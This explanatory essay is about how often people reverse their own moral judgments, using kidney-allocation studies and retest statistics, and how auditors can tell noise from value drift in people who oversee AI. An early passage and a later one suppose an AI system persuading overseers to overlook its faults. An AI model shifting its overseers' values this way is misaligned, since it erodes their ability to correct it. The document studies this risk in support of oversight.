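# How much human moral judgments vary on their own, and how large a change shows value drift in the people who oversee AI

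## What an audit of overseers' moral judgments compares

AI overseers are people who rate, approve or correct the behaviour of AI systems. Developers train models partly on overseers' ratings, and companies rely on overseers to catch harmful conduct by systems already in use. Long work with AI might change overseers' values, so an audit checks whether their moral judgments have changed. But people sometimes answer the same moral question differently on two dates, even when nobody has tried to influence them. An auditor who does not know how often this happens cannot tell whether changes in overseers' answers reflect chance or a change of values.

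### Who the overseers are and what they judge

Some overseers work on models in training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure in which developers collect people's preferences between a model's answers, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as a reward to adjust the first model. Developers now also train on material that models generate from written specifications, but human feedback still plays a central role.

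Other overseers review a system after release. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that conducts live job interviews for a recruitment firm. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews for faults such as interruptions, freezes and poor sound. Some overseers approve an agent's actions before it takes them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes agents that now write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. The person approving these actions may therefore have to decide whether to let an agent delete a colleague's files or keep a fact from a customer.

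An overseer can spend hours a day reading an AI system's account of its own conduct. If the account is persuasive and wrong, the overseer's sense of what is acceptable could move towards whatever the system tends to do, and the overseer's ratings would then train the next version to do more of it. Two studies offer some evidence for this concern, though neither followed overseers at work. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot instructed to persuade shifted people's moral ratings, and that the shift remained two weeks later. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the assistant Claude and found people who handed their moral judgments over to it, although severe cases of what they call disempowerment potential occurred in fewer than one conversation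 in a thousand.

Overseers also change their behaviour for reasons that have little to do with values. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of the coding agent Claude Code automatically approve all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product may all contribute. Someone who approves more actions in July than in January may simply have learned that the agent rarely breaks anything.

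### The same cases on two dates

The simplest audit compares one overseer's judgments of the same cases on two dates. For example, an overseer might judge 200 cases in January, marking the AI system's action in each as acceptable or unacceptable. In one case, a travel agent program hid a booking fee; in another, a coding agent deleted files without asking; in a third, a chatbot flattered a grieving user. The overseer then works with AI systems every day for six months and judges the same cases again in July. On 30 of them, the overseer gives the opposite verdict. Each opposite verdict is a reversal, so the reversal rate is 15%.

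The work may have changed this overseer's values, so that deception matters less to them than it did in January. Or the 30 cases may have been close calls both times that could have gone the other way on another day. The overseer may also have misread a few in January, been tired in July, or learned in between that the deleted files were easy to restore. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor would need to know how many verdicts the same person would have reversed after six months without AI, and comparing two dates doesn't show that.

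Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, made this kind of comparison for judgments of scientific quality rather than morals. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a human and came back unchanged, which the participants did not know would happen. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is small enough to be chance. Individual researchers' ratings changed much more. By the team's calculation, one person's rating had to shift by about 4.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Yet the importance that the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and the other criteria stayed much the same, as far as the study could measure.

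### Judgments, values and drift

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, defines a moral judgment as an evaluative judgment made in response to the violation of a moral norm. Malle distinguishes four kinds: evaluations (how bad something is), norm judgments (whether it is permissible, required or forbidden), judgments that an intentional act was morally wrong, and judgments of how much blame someone deserves. An overseer who scores a finished conversation for harm makes an evaluation, while one who approves an agent's next step makes a norm judgment, since the agent has not acted yet. Badness comes in degrees, so an auditor can compare average scores, but permissibility is mostly a matter of yes or no, so the auditor counts how many answers reversed. The auditor also has to ask the same question each time. Asking in January how bad an action was and in July whether it was permissible would compare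 two different kinds of judgment.

A value is broader than a judgment. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. The opinion that this chatbot should not have flattered this user is a judgment, and it may draw on several values at once, such as honesty, kindness and respect for the user. For that reason, Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer people's values from their answers to specific questions. Somebody who names freedom of speech as the most important goal for society may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control. Answers can also change when values don't. For example, in one well-known questionnaire, more people choose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal when inflation is high.

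Value drift is a lasting change in what a person treats as morally important that did not come from reasons they would endorse. When a lasting change does come from such reasons, it is reasoned revision. For example, an overseer might become stricter about flattery after reading about the harm it does to lonely users and thinking it over, which is reasoned revision. An overseer has drifted if they stop minding flattery after seeing ten thousand examples of it and would be dismayed to learn this.

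The definition uses the person's own reasons because a neutral standard is hard to find. A contributor to the online discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* pointed out that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. That leaves a difficult case, in which drift has also changed the reasons the person would endorse.

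Retest instability, also called occasion noise, is the difference between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions when nothing relevant has changed. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* gives the example of a judge who treats the same case differently when tired or in a hurry than when rested. Social Science Space's *Daniel Kahneman on Noise* (2021) describes a fingerprint analyst who examines the same print twice, with no new information, and declares a match one time and an inconclusive result the other. If the analyst had learned something new about the case in between, the change would not count as noise.

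The noise floor is the amount of change an audit would record if nobody's values had changed. It includes retest instability and anything else that changes people's answers but not their values, such as a reworded question or a news scandal that makes everyone judge more strictly for a week.

Measuring retest instability assumes that people neither remember their first answers nor truly change between tests, as *Reliability of the quality of life-aged care consumers (QOL-ACC) and EQ-5D-5L* explains for health questionnaires. If the gap is only an hour, memory makes people look too consistent, while over several years real changes get counted as noise. Fundamental changes in people's life values take years, according to *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, so differences that appear within a few days or weeks are probably mostly noise.

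### Three statistics

Suppose four overseers rate how bad an action was, from 0 to 10, and give it 4, 4, 8 and 8. The average is 6 and every rating lies 2 points from it. The standard deviation is a measure of this spread, roughly the typical distance from the average, and here it is 2. (To calculate it, one squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the square root.)

The retest correlation measures how closely people's scores on one occasion match their scores on another. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in rank and spacing, and 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the average of the four ratings rises from 6 to 7 and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. Three possible second rounds for the same four people show how the two statistics differ.

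| Ratings on the second date (first date: 4, 4, 8, 8) | Average | Retest correlation | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 9, 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4, 8, 4, 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 4, 4 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, everyone has become stricter by one point, but the correlation is still perfect, so an auditor who looked only at the correlation would miss the change. An auditor who looked only at averages would miss the change in the last row, where every overseer has swapped a mild view for a severe one or the reverse and the average has stayed the same.

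*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports two surveys of the same people. The average importance they gave to self-enhancement, a group of values to do with power and success, fell from 3.32 to 3.25. The standard deviation was about 0.9, so d was a negligible −0.08. The retest correlation was 0.78, so people's positions relative to one another changed somewhat even though the average barely did.

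A correlation below 1 can come from real change in people or from noise in their answers, and measuring on several dates can help distinguish the two. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a twelve-year panel study, the average correlation for nine values was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve, so most of the drop from 1 had appeared within the first year. Noise in the answers would produce that pattern, but steady change in people's values would be unlikely to.

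Differences between raters can be large on this scale. Two reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's study differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches of interviews. The AI agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the five months, but the raw scores flattened when the stricter reviewer joined, which hid much of that improvement. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because the reviewers' work overlapped, but their correction assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant, and value drift could make that assumption false.

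### False alarms and missed drift

Auditors can mistake noise for drift (a false positive) or real drift for noise (a false negative). Clinicians can make the same errors when judging whether a patient has improved. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, simulated measurements before and after treatment to see how often two standard rules produce each error.

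After a false alarm, a competent overseer may lose their job and the developer may throw away sound ratings. Overseers can also be punished for changing their minds for good reasons. If they know that inconsistency gets people removed, they have a motive to write down their answers and repeat them at the next audit, which then no longer measures their moral judgment. When an audit misses real drift, the overseer goes on approving conduct they would once have stopped, the ratings go into training, and the next audit may take the drifted judgments as its starting point. If the AI system caused the drift, the faults that get through are those it taught the overseer to overlook.

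A stricter threshold for raising the alarm reduces false alarms but misses more drift. Better evidence can reduce both errors. Malle describes an experiment in which people decided whether words named morally wrong actions. When they answered in under half a second on average, their false-alarm rate was 32% and their miss rate was 30%. When they had up to 0.8 seconds, the rates fell to 10% and 12%. An auditor can similarly reduce both errors by comparing judgments on more cases and more dates.

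Even a fairly accurate audit produces many false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose 5 overseers out of 100 have drifted, and the audit catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 95. It then flags about nine people, about five of whom have not drifted.

### The argument

All this leads to a short argument about what an audit can show:

1. People's moral judgments vary from one date to another even when nobody influences them.
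2. An audit records judgments and has no direct view of values.
3. So a change in an overseer's judgments is evidence of value drift only if it exceeds that ordinary variation or differs from it in kind.

How much the first premise matters depends on how often people reverse their own verdicts. If they reversed one in a thousand, the argument would still be true but would have no practical importance. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case.

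The second premise applies even if an auditor asks overseers for their reasons, because a stated reason is one more answer and can also vary from day to day. Keswani and colleagues favour something like asking for reasons. Some of their participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, and nobody could tell from the choices alone whether these people were tired or had worked out what they thought. Inspecting a single reversal does not help either. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that noise is a property of many judgments together and that nobody can identify it in any particular one.

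The conclusion follows a rule familiar in medicine. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, defines reliable change as the extent to which a person's change in score exceeds what measurement error alone would produce. The words "in kind" mean that the pattern of changes can also show drift, not just their number. Thirty reversals scattered over unrelated cases, half towards leniency and half towards strictness, look like noise, but thirty that all excuse deception by an AI system do not.

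An overseer's values can drift by so little that the effect is smaller than the normal variation in their moral judgments. An audit of that overseer will not show the drift, but it may still do harm. Auditors can find smaller changes by testing many overseers together, because random reversals in opposite directions tend to cancel in an average. However, averaging does not remove an influence that moves everyone's judgments the same way.

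## How often people reverse their own moral judgments

Two research projects on kidney transplants give the most direct evidence on how often people reverse their own moral judgments. In both, volunteers chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, then saw some of the same pairs again in later sessions. Nobody tried to change their minds in between, so their reversals give a reasonable estimate of how much moral judgments vary on their own, at least for choices of this kind.

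### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies with volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked volunteers in each study to complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of transplant patients per session. Study One described patients by the decades of life they would gain from the transplant, how many children depended on them, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. Study Two described them by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours after the operation and weight.

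Most pairs were random combinations of these facts, but six pairs appeared in every session. Participants saw each of the six once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two, so someone who finished Study Two judged each one 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the order of the facts so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer from memory.

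Three of the six cases were meant to be uncontroversial and three controversial. In one uncontroversial case, 99.5% of choices favored a patient of normal weight who had waited seven years over a morbidly obese patient who had waited one year and could work fewer hours. Both would gain ten years of life, and neither had dependents. In one controversial case, an underweight patient had an elderly dependent and had waited two years longer than an obese patient with no dependents. But the obese patient would gain twenty years of life rather than ten and work twice as many hours. The choices split 53 to 47.

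Boerstler and colleagues measured each person's stability on each case as the share of the person's answers that matched the one they gave more often. Someone who chose patient A 16 times out of 20 and patient B the other four times has a stability of 80%, and the remaining 20% is their instability. Stability can't be lower than 50%, because the more frequent answer must make up at least half of the total.

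In Study Two, average stability was 99% or higher on each uncontroversial case and between 86% and 88% on the controversial ones. On the controversial cases, some people never changed their answer, while others split theirs evenly between the two patients. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time to all six cases.

Study One had only 19 people in its analysis and produced fewer reversals. Its uncontroversial cases again had a stability of about 99%. In two of the three cases that the researchers expected to be controversial, 92% of the choices went to the same patient, and average stability was 94 to 95%. The third case divided people 59 to 41, and its stability was 90%. In their abstract, Boerstler and colleagues put instability on controversial cases at around 10 to 18%, but the figures in their tables are only 10 to 14%.

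### More people and more trade-offs

Keswani and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, used a similar design with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for up to five sessions of about 22 minutes each, spaced about 45 hours apart on average. They analyzed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each patient now had eight features, including the chance that their body would reject the kidney. Participants saw six repeated cases twice per session, so each person judged each case between six and ten times.

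The team varied the difficulty of the repeated cases by changing the number of trade-offs. In the two easiest cases, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In one of these, the second patient's only advantage was gaining five more years of life. In two harder cases, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. One of these compared a patient who had no criminal record and did not drink with one who had three dependents and a healthier weight. In the last two cases, which had the most trade-offs, the patients differed on all eight features.

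The team's range of 6 to 20% covers the average instability on these six cases, which again means the share of answers that departed from a person's usual choice. Stability was highest in the two cases with a single feature on one side and significantly lower in the other four. (One sentence in the paper describes stability as the share of answers that deviate from the usual choice, but the formula beneath it counts the answers that match.)

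In both projects, people were less consistent with themselves on the cases where they disagreed more with one another. An auditor can therefore survey a group of overseers once to find which cases divide them, and expect more reversals on those. Guessing which cases will be divisive is riskier, as the two failed "controversial" cases in Study One show. Keswani and colleagues instead tried out 17 candidate cases on 67 people and picked six with a wide range of agreement.

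### From stability to a reversal rate

An auditor who compares moral judgments from two dates needs to know how often the same person's answers differ, which stability does not directly measure.

A person who chooses patient A four times in five has a stability of 80%. If an auditor picks two of this person's answers at random, they will be A and then B in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, and B and then A in another 16%. The person's reversal rate is therefore 32%, although their instability is 20%. For any person with stability *s*, the reversal rate is 2 × *s* × (1 − *s*).

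Putting a group's average stability into that formula overestimates the group's reversal rate, because some people are more stable than others. Suppose one person has a stability of 100% and another 50%. Their average stability is 75%, for which the formula gives a reversal rate of 37.5%. But the first person never reverses and the second reverses half the time, so their average reversal rate is actually 25%.

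The correction uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The average of *s* × (1 − *s*) equals the average of *s* minus the average of *s*², and the average of *s*² equals the square of the mean plus the variance. For a group, then:

reversal rate = 2 × (mean × (1 − mean) − variance)

In the example with two people, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the variance is 0.0625. The formula gives 2 × (0.1875 − 0.0625) = 0.25, which is correct.

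Across the three controversial cases in Study Two, mean stability was 0.867, with a standard deviation of about 0.143. This gives a reversal rate of 2 × (0.867 × 0.133 − 0.0204), or about 19%. An auditor who used the 13% instability as the reversal rate would expect too few reversals and could mistake ordinary noise for drift.

The same calculation for all the repeated cases gives these results:

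| Repeated case in Boerstler and colleagues | Share of choices for the more popular patient | Mean stability (standard deviation) | Reversal rate between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study Two, controversial case 1 | 63% | 85.8% (14.1) | 20% |
| Study Two, controversial case 2 | 53% | 86.4% (14.4) | 19% |
| Study Two, controversial case 3 | 72% | 87.9% (14.5) | 17% |
| Study One, "controversial" case 1 | 92% | 95.3% (12.3) | 6% |
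| Study One, "controversial" case 2 | 92% | 93.9% (13.4) | 8% |
| Study One, controversial case 3 | 59% | 89.7% (15.1) | 14% |
| Six uncontroversial cases, both studies | 99% or more | 98.9 to 99.6% | 1 to 2% |

These rates are slightly too low because the formula includes cases where the auditor draws the same answer twice, which can't produce a difference. For someone who gave 20 answers, correcting for this multiplies the rate by 20/19, so 19% would become 20%.

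For the larger project, Keswani and colleagues show the spread of stability on each case only in a chart, so the reversal rate can't be calculated exactly, but the average gives a range. For a given average, the reversal rate is highest if everyone is equally unstable. It is lowest if some people never change their answer and the rest choose at random, in which case it equals the instability. An instability of 6% therefore means a reversal rate between 6 and 11%, and an instability of 20% means one between 20 and 32%. Each person gave only six to ten answers per case, so correcting for the chance of drawing the same answer twice would raise these reversal rates by between a ninth and a fifth.

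People seem to reverse their judgments at similar rates on a different kind of moral question. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing others. Between 8 and 20% of participants reversed their judgment about whether the person should make the sacrifice. Overseers who approve or block an AI agent's next step also judge whether an action should be taken, and they do this more often than they choose between two patients.

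People who reverse 19% of their answers are far from choosing at random. On the most evenly divided case in Study Two, answers from two different people would differ about half the time, but two answers from the same person differed only 19% of the time. Most people had a view of the case, even if they did not always answer in line with it.

### What the rates mean for a count of reversals

The overseer in the earlier example reversed 30 of 200 verdicts between January and July. If all 200 cases were as controversial as the controversial ones in Study Two, ordinary variation would produce about 38 reversals, and this overseer would be slightly more consistent than average. If all 200 were uncontroversial, ordinary variation would produce two or three, and 30 would be alarming. If about 155 were controversial and 45 were not, ordinary variation would produce about 30. The auditor cannot interpret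 the total without knowing how controversial the cases were, and should count reversals on controversial and uncontroversial cases separately.

The auditor also needs to know how stable each person's judgments normally are. On any one of the controversial cases in Study Two, between about a quarter and two-fifths of participants never changed their answer. (The published counts add up to 55 people rather than 52, so these shares are approximate.) A few others split their answers almost evenly. Someone with a stability of 60% will reverse 48% of the time without any change of values, while someone with a stability of 100% won't reverse at all. An auditor who expected both to reverse 19% of the time would mistake the first person's normal variation for drift, and would still pass the second if they began reversing one verdict in six.

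A stability figure also doesn't show when a person's answers changed. Someone who chose patient A every day in the first week and patient B every day in the second would have a stability of 50%, the same as someone who chose at random every day. The conversion has the same weakness, because it treats all pairs of answers alike, whether they came days apart or in the same session. For the person who switched once, answers on neighbouring days would nearly always agree, while answers from the first and last days would always differ. To tell these two people apart, an auditor has to keep their answers in order.

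### Ratings and questionnaires

Many moral judgments are ratings, and psychologists usually report the consistency of ratings as a retest correlation. One study of this kind, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), surveyed 122 adults twice to measure how utilitarian they were, meaning how readily they accepted harm to some people for a better overall outcome. It found strong consistency between the two sessions, which counts against the view that people's moral principles are too fragile to last from one occasion to the next.

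However, people who answer sacrificial dilemmas consistently may not be applying a consistent principle. The usual dilemma offers a choice between harming someone to save more people and doing nothing. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, such dilemmas do not distinguish between sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. A person who refuses the sacrifice both times they are asked may have kept a principle against killing, or may just dislike taking action.

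*Moralized Rationality* gives exact figures for another questionnaire, which measures how far people treat reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter. The researchers gave the same questions again to people from two of their earlier studies. The retest correlation was 0.75 for the group retested after two months, 0.79 for the group retested after four, and 0.77 for both groups together. Consistency did not fall as the gap grew, which again points to noise rather than steady change. But each group had only about a hundred people, so the results could not rule out a fall from 0.75 at two months to about 0.66 at four.

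The researchers call these scores highly stable, and they are by the standards of psychological questionnaires, but a correlation of 0.77 still allows many reversals. If an auditor divides people into those who score above and below the average, and the scores follow a bell curve on both dates, the share of people who change sides is arccos(*r*)/π, where *r* is the retest correlation. For 0.77 that is 22%, slightly more than the reversal rate on the contested kidney cases. So the high correlations from questionnaires and the frequent reversals in the kidney studies are largely two ways of describing a similar amount of variation.

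The comparison is only rough. A questionnaire score combines several answers, and their errors partly cancel, so a single rating usually has a lower retest correlation than the full score. Fewer people would also change sides if the dividing line were somewhere other than the middle. If an overseer thinks nearly every action in a set is acceptable, small changes in how bad each one seems will rarely change the verdict.

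Questionnaires also tend to cover general views, which may be steadier than verdicts on close cases. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that attitudes tend to survive a direct challenge when people see a moral basis for them. An overseer may firmly believe that AI systems should not deceive anyone and still waver over whether a travel-booking program was deceptive when it showed a fee in small print. Asking only about the general view would miss this wavering. An audit meant to protect the ratings used in training has to include cases like the ones the overseer rates.

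### When everyone moves together

A retest correlation is not affected by a change that is the same for everyone, because the calculation first subtracts each date's average from the scores on that date. It therefore does not show a change like the one in the earlier example, where all four overseers became one point stricter.

Real shifts would be less uniform, but they would still barely change the correlation. Suppose each overseer would otherwise have given the same rating on both dates, but ratings rose by an average of one standard deviation, which would be a very large moral change by most standards. Suppose also that the size of the rise varied between overseers, with a standard deviation one fifth that of the original ratings, and was unrelated to their original ratings. The correlation would then fall only from 1 to 0.98.

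Comparing averages would reveal such a shift, and averages seem to be much steadier than individual answers. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement*, tested this over a few months that could have been unusually disruptive. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how relevant harm, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity are to a person's moral judgments. The 237 participants had first answered some or all of its questions in September 2019 or February 2020, and answered the same ones again between March and May 2020. The researchers expected the threat of disease to make people care more about authority, loyalty and purity.

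Average scores on the five foundations barely changed across the whole sample, with shifts between −0.04 and 0.03 standard deviations. Among the 73 people who took the full questionnaire twice, about six months apart, the averages fell by between 0.02 and 0.09 standard deviations. The data were also precise enough to rule out a large effect. For purity, the researchers calculate that the average could have risen by at most about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

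Individuals may still have changed in opposite directions. In the same study, 14 participants chose a different political label (liberal, moderate or conservative) the second time. Boerstler and colleagues cite other work in which the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had imperfect retest reliability, so some people's scores probably changed too.

### From volunteers to overseers

All these figures come from people who differ from professional overseers, and most participants in the kidney studies did not finish. In Study Two, 82 people started, 52 gave enough answers for the analysis and 29 completed everything. In the larger project, only 132 of 1,410 participants completed all five sessions. The people who stayed had also passed attention checks, and the smaller project admitted only people with a good record on earlier Prolific tasks. Someone who gives up after two sessions, or who clicks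 through without reading, is probably less consistent than someone who finishes. The published reversal rates may therefore be too low for an unselected group.

Vartanova and colleagues checked for a similar problem, since 29% of their original participants did not return. The first answers of those who left did not differ significantly from those of the people who stayed. This suggests that the dropouts did not distort the group's average, but they may still have been unusually inconsistent, which can't be measured in people who answered only once.

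The smaller kidney project's estimates are also imprecise because its samples were small. With 52 people and a standard deviation of about 14 points, the average stability on a controversial case could be off by about 4 points in either direction. In Study One, which had 19 people, the margin of error for the one case that divided them is about 7 points. The larger project makes it unlikely that the main result is due to who happened to sign up, although its participants judged the same kind of case.

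No real patient gained or lost a kidney through these choices, and the participants had no professional duty to get them right. Boerstler and colleagues point out that doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent. Overseers may have written guidelines and training, which should make them more consistent, but they may also judge hundreds of cases a day, and fatigue may make them less careful. The participants also had to choose one of the two patients even if they saw no reason to prefer either. An overseer who can mark a case as unclear may reverse fewer verdicts outright.

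The gap between tests was also much shorter than in a typical audit. Participants in the larger project took the sessions about two days apart, and those who completed all five finished within about nine days on average. Some may have recognised a pair of patients despite the shuffling, and so looked more consistent than they were. Keswani and colleagues also found that statistical models of a person's choices matched slightly less closely when the sessions were further apart. Over six months, an overseer would forget more and have more time to change for reasons unrelated to AI. On cases as contested as those in Study Two, a reversal rate of 19% is therefore probably closer to the minimum an auditor should expect than to the maximum.

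## Whether reversals come from error, indecision or a change of mind

A person may give the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday for one of three reasons. They may have a settled view but have made an error on one of the days, such as misreading a number or clicking on the wrong patient. They may be undecided about a close case and could answer either way on any day. Or they may have changed their mind and will go on choosing patient B. Error and indecision both produce retest instability. Only a change of mind can be value drift, though it can also be reasoned revision.

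### What a third answer adds

Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that researchers cannot tell real change from random fluctuation with answers from only two dates. A third date can help, because someone who changed their mind between the first two dates should give the new answer again on the third.

When reversals come from error or indecision, a person who reverses is as likely to go back to the first answer as to keep the new one. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of choosing patient A over patient B each time they are asked. Over three answers, the chance of A, B, A is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12.8%, and the chance of B, A, B is 3.2%, so they reverse and then go back 16% of the time. The chances of A, B, B and B, A, A are 3.2% and 12.8%, so they reverse and keep the new answer another 16% of the time. The two outcomes are equally likely for any percentage.

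An auditor could test the overseer who reversed 30 of 200 verdicts between January and July by showing them those 30 cases again in October. If the reversals were all noise, about 15 verdicts should return to what they were in January. If the overseer had changed their mind about all 30, nearly all should stay as they were in July. If some reversals were noise and others were real changes, the number of verdicts that stay minus the number that return roughly equals the number of real changes. For example, if 20 stay and 10 return, that suggests about 10 real changes. With only 30 reversals this estimate is rough, because chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 11.

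Longer gaps between tests also help distinguish changes of mind from noise, because real changes add up over time, while reversals caused by noise stop becoming more common once people have forgotten their earlier answers.

Neither test can distinguish error from indecision, because the two look the same over time. An auditor has to compare close cases with clear ones to separate them.

| Explanation | Third answer after A, then B | Longer gap between tests | Where reversals occur |
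|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A or B equally often | No more reversals | Slips occur on close and clear cases alike |
| Indecision | A or B equally often | No more reversals | Mostly on close cases |
| Change of mind | Usually B | More reversals | Possible on either |

### Slips and haste in the kidney studies

In Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues gave participants a chance to correct slips. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney, and participants had to click to continue or go back. They went back in under 2% of trials on every repeated case, including the controversial ones, even though 12 to 14% of answers on the controversial cases differed from the person's usual choice.

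The window could only catch mistakes that people noticed at once, and someone who has clicked "continue" hundreds of times may stop reading it. The uncontroversial cases in Study Two can be used to estimate how often people slipped, whether or not they noticed. People are as likely to slip on an obvious case as on a hard one, but only 0.4 to 1% of answers to the uncontroversial cases differed from the person's usual choice. Slips therefore explain perhaps one of the 12 to 14 percentage points.

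Rushing does not explain the rest of the reversals, because leaving out the fastest answers did not raise stability. In Study Two, average stability across all the repeated cases was 93.1%. It was 93.0% when the researchers kept only answers that took at least three seconds, and 92.1% when they kept only those that took at least nine.

People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. On each controversial case, the median time for these answers was 8 seconds, compared with 6 for the usual ones. The averages differed by 1.4 to 4.6 seconds. This exploratory analysis pooled answers from different people, and the least stable participants, who made most of the reversals, may be slower in general. Keswani and colleagues also found that people who took longer over a repeated case were somewhat less consistent on it. Whether some people are always slower or people slow down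 on particular answers, the longer times suggest difficulty more than carelessness.

### How close a case is for the person judging it

The difficulty of a case seems to depend on how evenly the facts balance for the person judging them, rather than on how many facts there are to compare. One of the uncontroversial pairs in Study Two differed on all five facts, as the controversial pairs did, and its stability was still 99%.

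Both research teams measured this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyze choices between two options. It gives every fact about a patient a weight, which can differ from person to person. The difference between the patients on each fact, multiplied by its weight, adds to the gap between their scores:

gap = *w*₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + *w*₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …

The gap is the log of the odds that the person chooses patient A, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives almost 100%.

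The table applies the model to two real pairs from Study Two, using weights for an imaginary participant. This participant adds 0.2 for each year of life gained, 1 for each elderly dependent, 0.6 for each year on the waiting list, 0.04 for each weekly working hour and 0.4 for being of normal weight rather than overweight.

| Fact | Close case: A and B | Adds to gap | Clear case: A and B | Adds to gap |
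|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 and 20 | +1.0 | 20 and 5 | +3.0 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 and 1 | +1.0 | 2 and 0 | +2.0 |
| Years waiting | 5 and 7 | −1.2 | 5 and 3 | +1.2 |
| Weekly working hours | 10 and 30 | −0.8 | 30 and 40 | −0.4 |
| Weight | Normal and overweight | +0.4 | Normal and overweight | +0.4 |
| **Gap** | | **+0.4** | | **+6.2** |
| **Chance of choosing A** | | **60%** | | **99.8%** |

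If asked about the close case twice, this participant would give different answers 48% of the time. Someone who cared three times as much about dependents would have a gap of 2.4 and a 92% chance of choosing A. The same case can therefore be close for one person and fairly clear for another, which would explain why some participants never changed their answer on cases that divided the group.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights from their choices, then compared the gaps with how stable the participant's answers were. On the controversial cases, people with larger gaps tended to be more stable (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.54). On the uncontroversial cases, nearly everyone was perfectly stable, so there was little variation to explain. Keswani and colleagues found the same relationship on all six of their repeated cases.

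Part of the relationship could come from the method. Boerstler and colleagues included the repeated cases when they estimated the weights, so someone who split their answers evenly on a case would have pulled those two patients' scores together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from only the other cases. However, their score gaps depend on the overall size of a person's weights, and someone who answers haphazardly on every case gets weights near zero, which makes every case look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided that problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since each team avoided the other's problem and both found the relationship, it is probably real.

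Even so, a small gap does not prove indecision. A person might slightly prefer patient A but make a subtle error by weighing the facts a little differently each time. We cannot rule this out from choices alone, though it makes little sense to say that someone who splits 20 answers almost evenly has a settled view and misreports it half the time. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that the person may instead consider the patients equally deserving and pick either one, so that their answers vary without any change in their view of the case. The researchers also caution that they have no causal evidence, since they did not experimentally vary the possible causes of instability.

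### Signs of a change of mind

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided by training a separate statistical model on each participant's choices in each session. They compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, predictions from two sessions of the same person matched on about 80% of pairs on average, and predictions for different people matched on 73%. For comparison, the researchers simulated participants who followed one fixed rule throughout, and predictions from their sessions matched on 89%.

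The researchers treat the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But noise in the real participants' answers could also have produced it, because the simulated participants made no mistakes and were never undecided.

The larger project has better evidence of changes of mind. A person's session models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, which we would not expect from noise alone, but the correlation was only −0.12.

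Keswani and colleagues also grouped the 404 participants by how consistent their answers and session models were. The 196 people with the more consistent answers tended to rely more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. Another 55 were inconsistent on the repeated cases but weighed the facts in much the same way throughout, as undecided people would. The other 153 were inconsistent and also weighed the facts differently from session to session.

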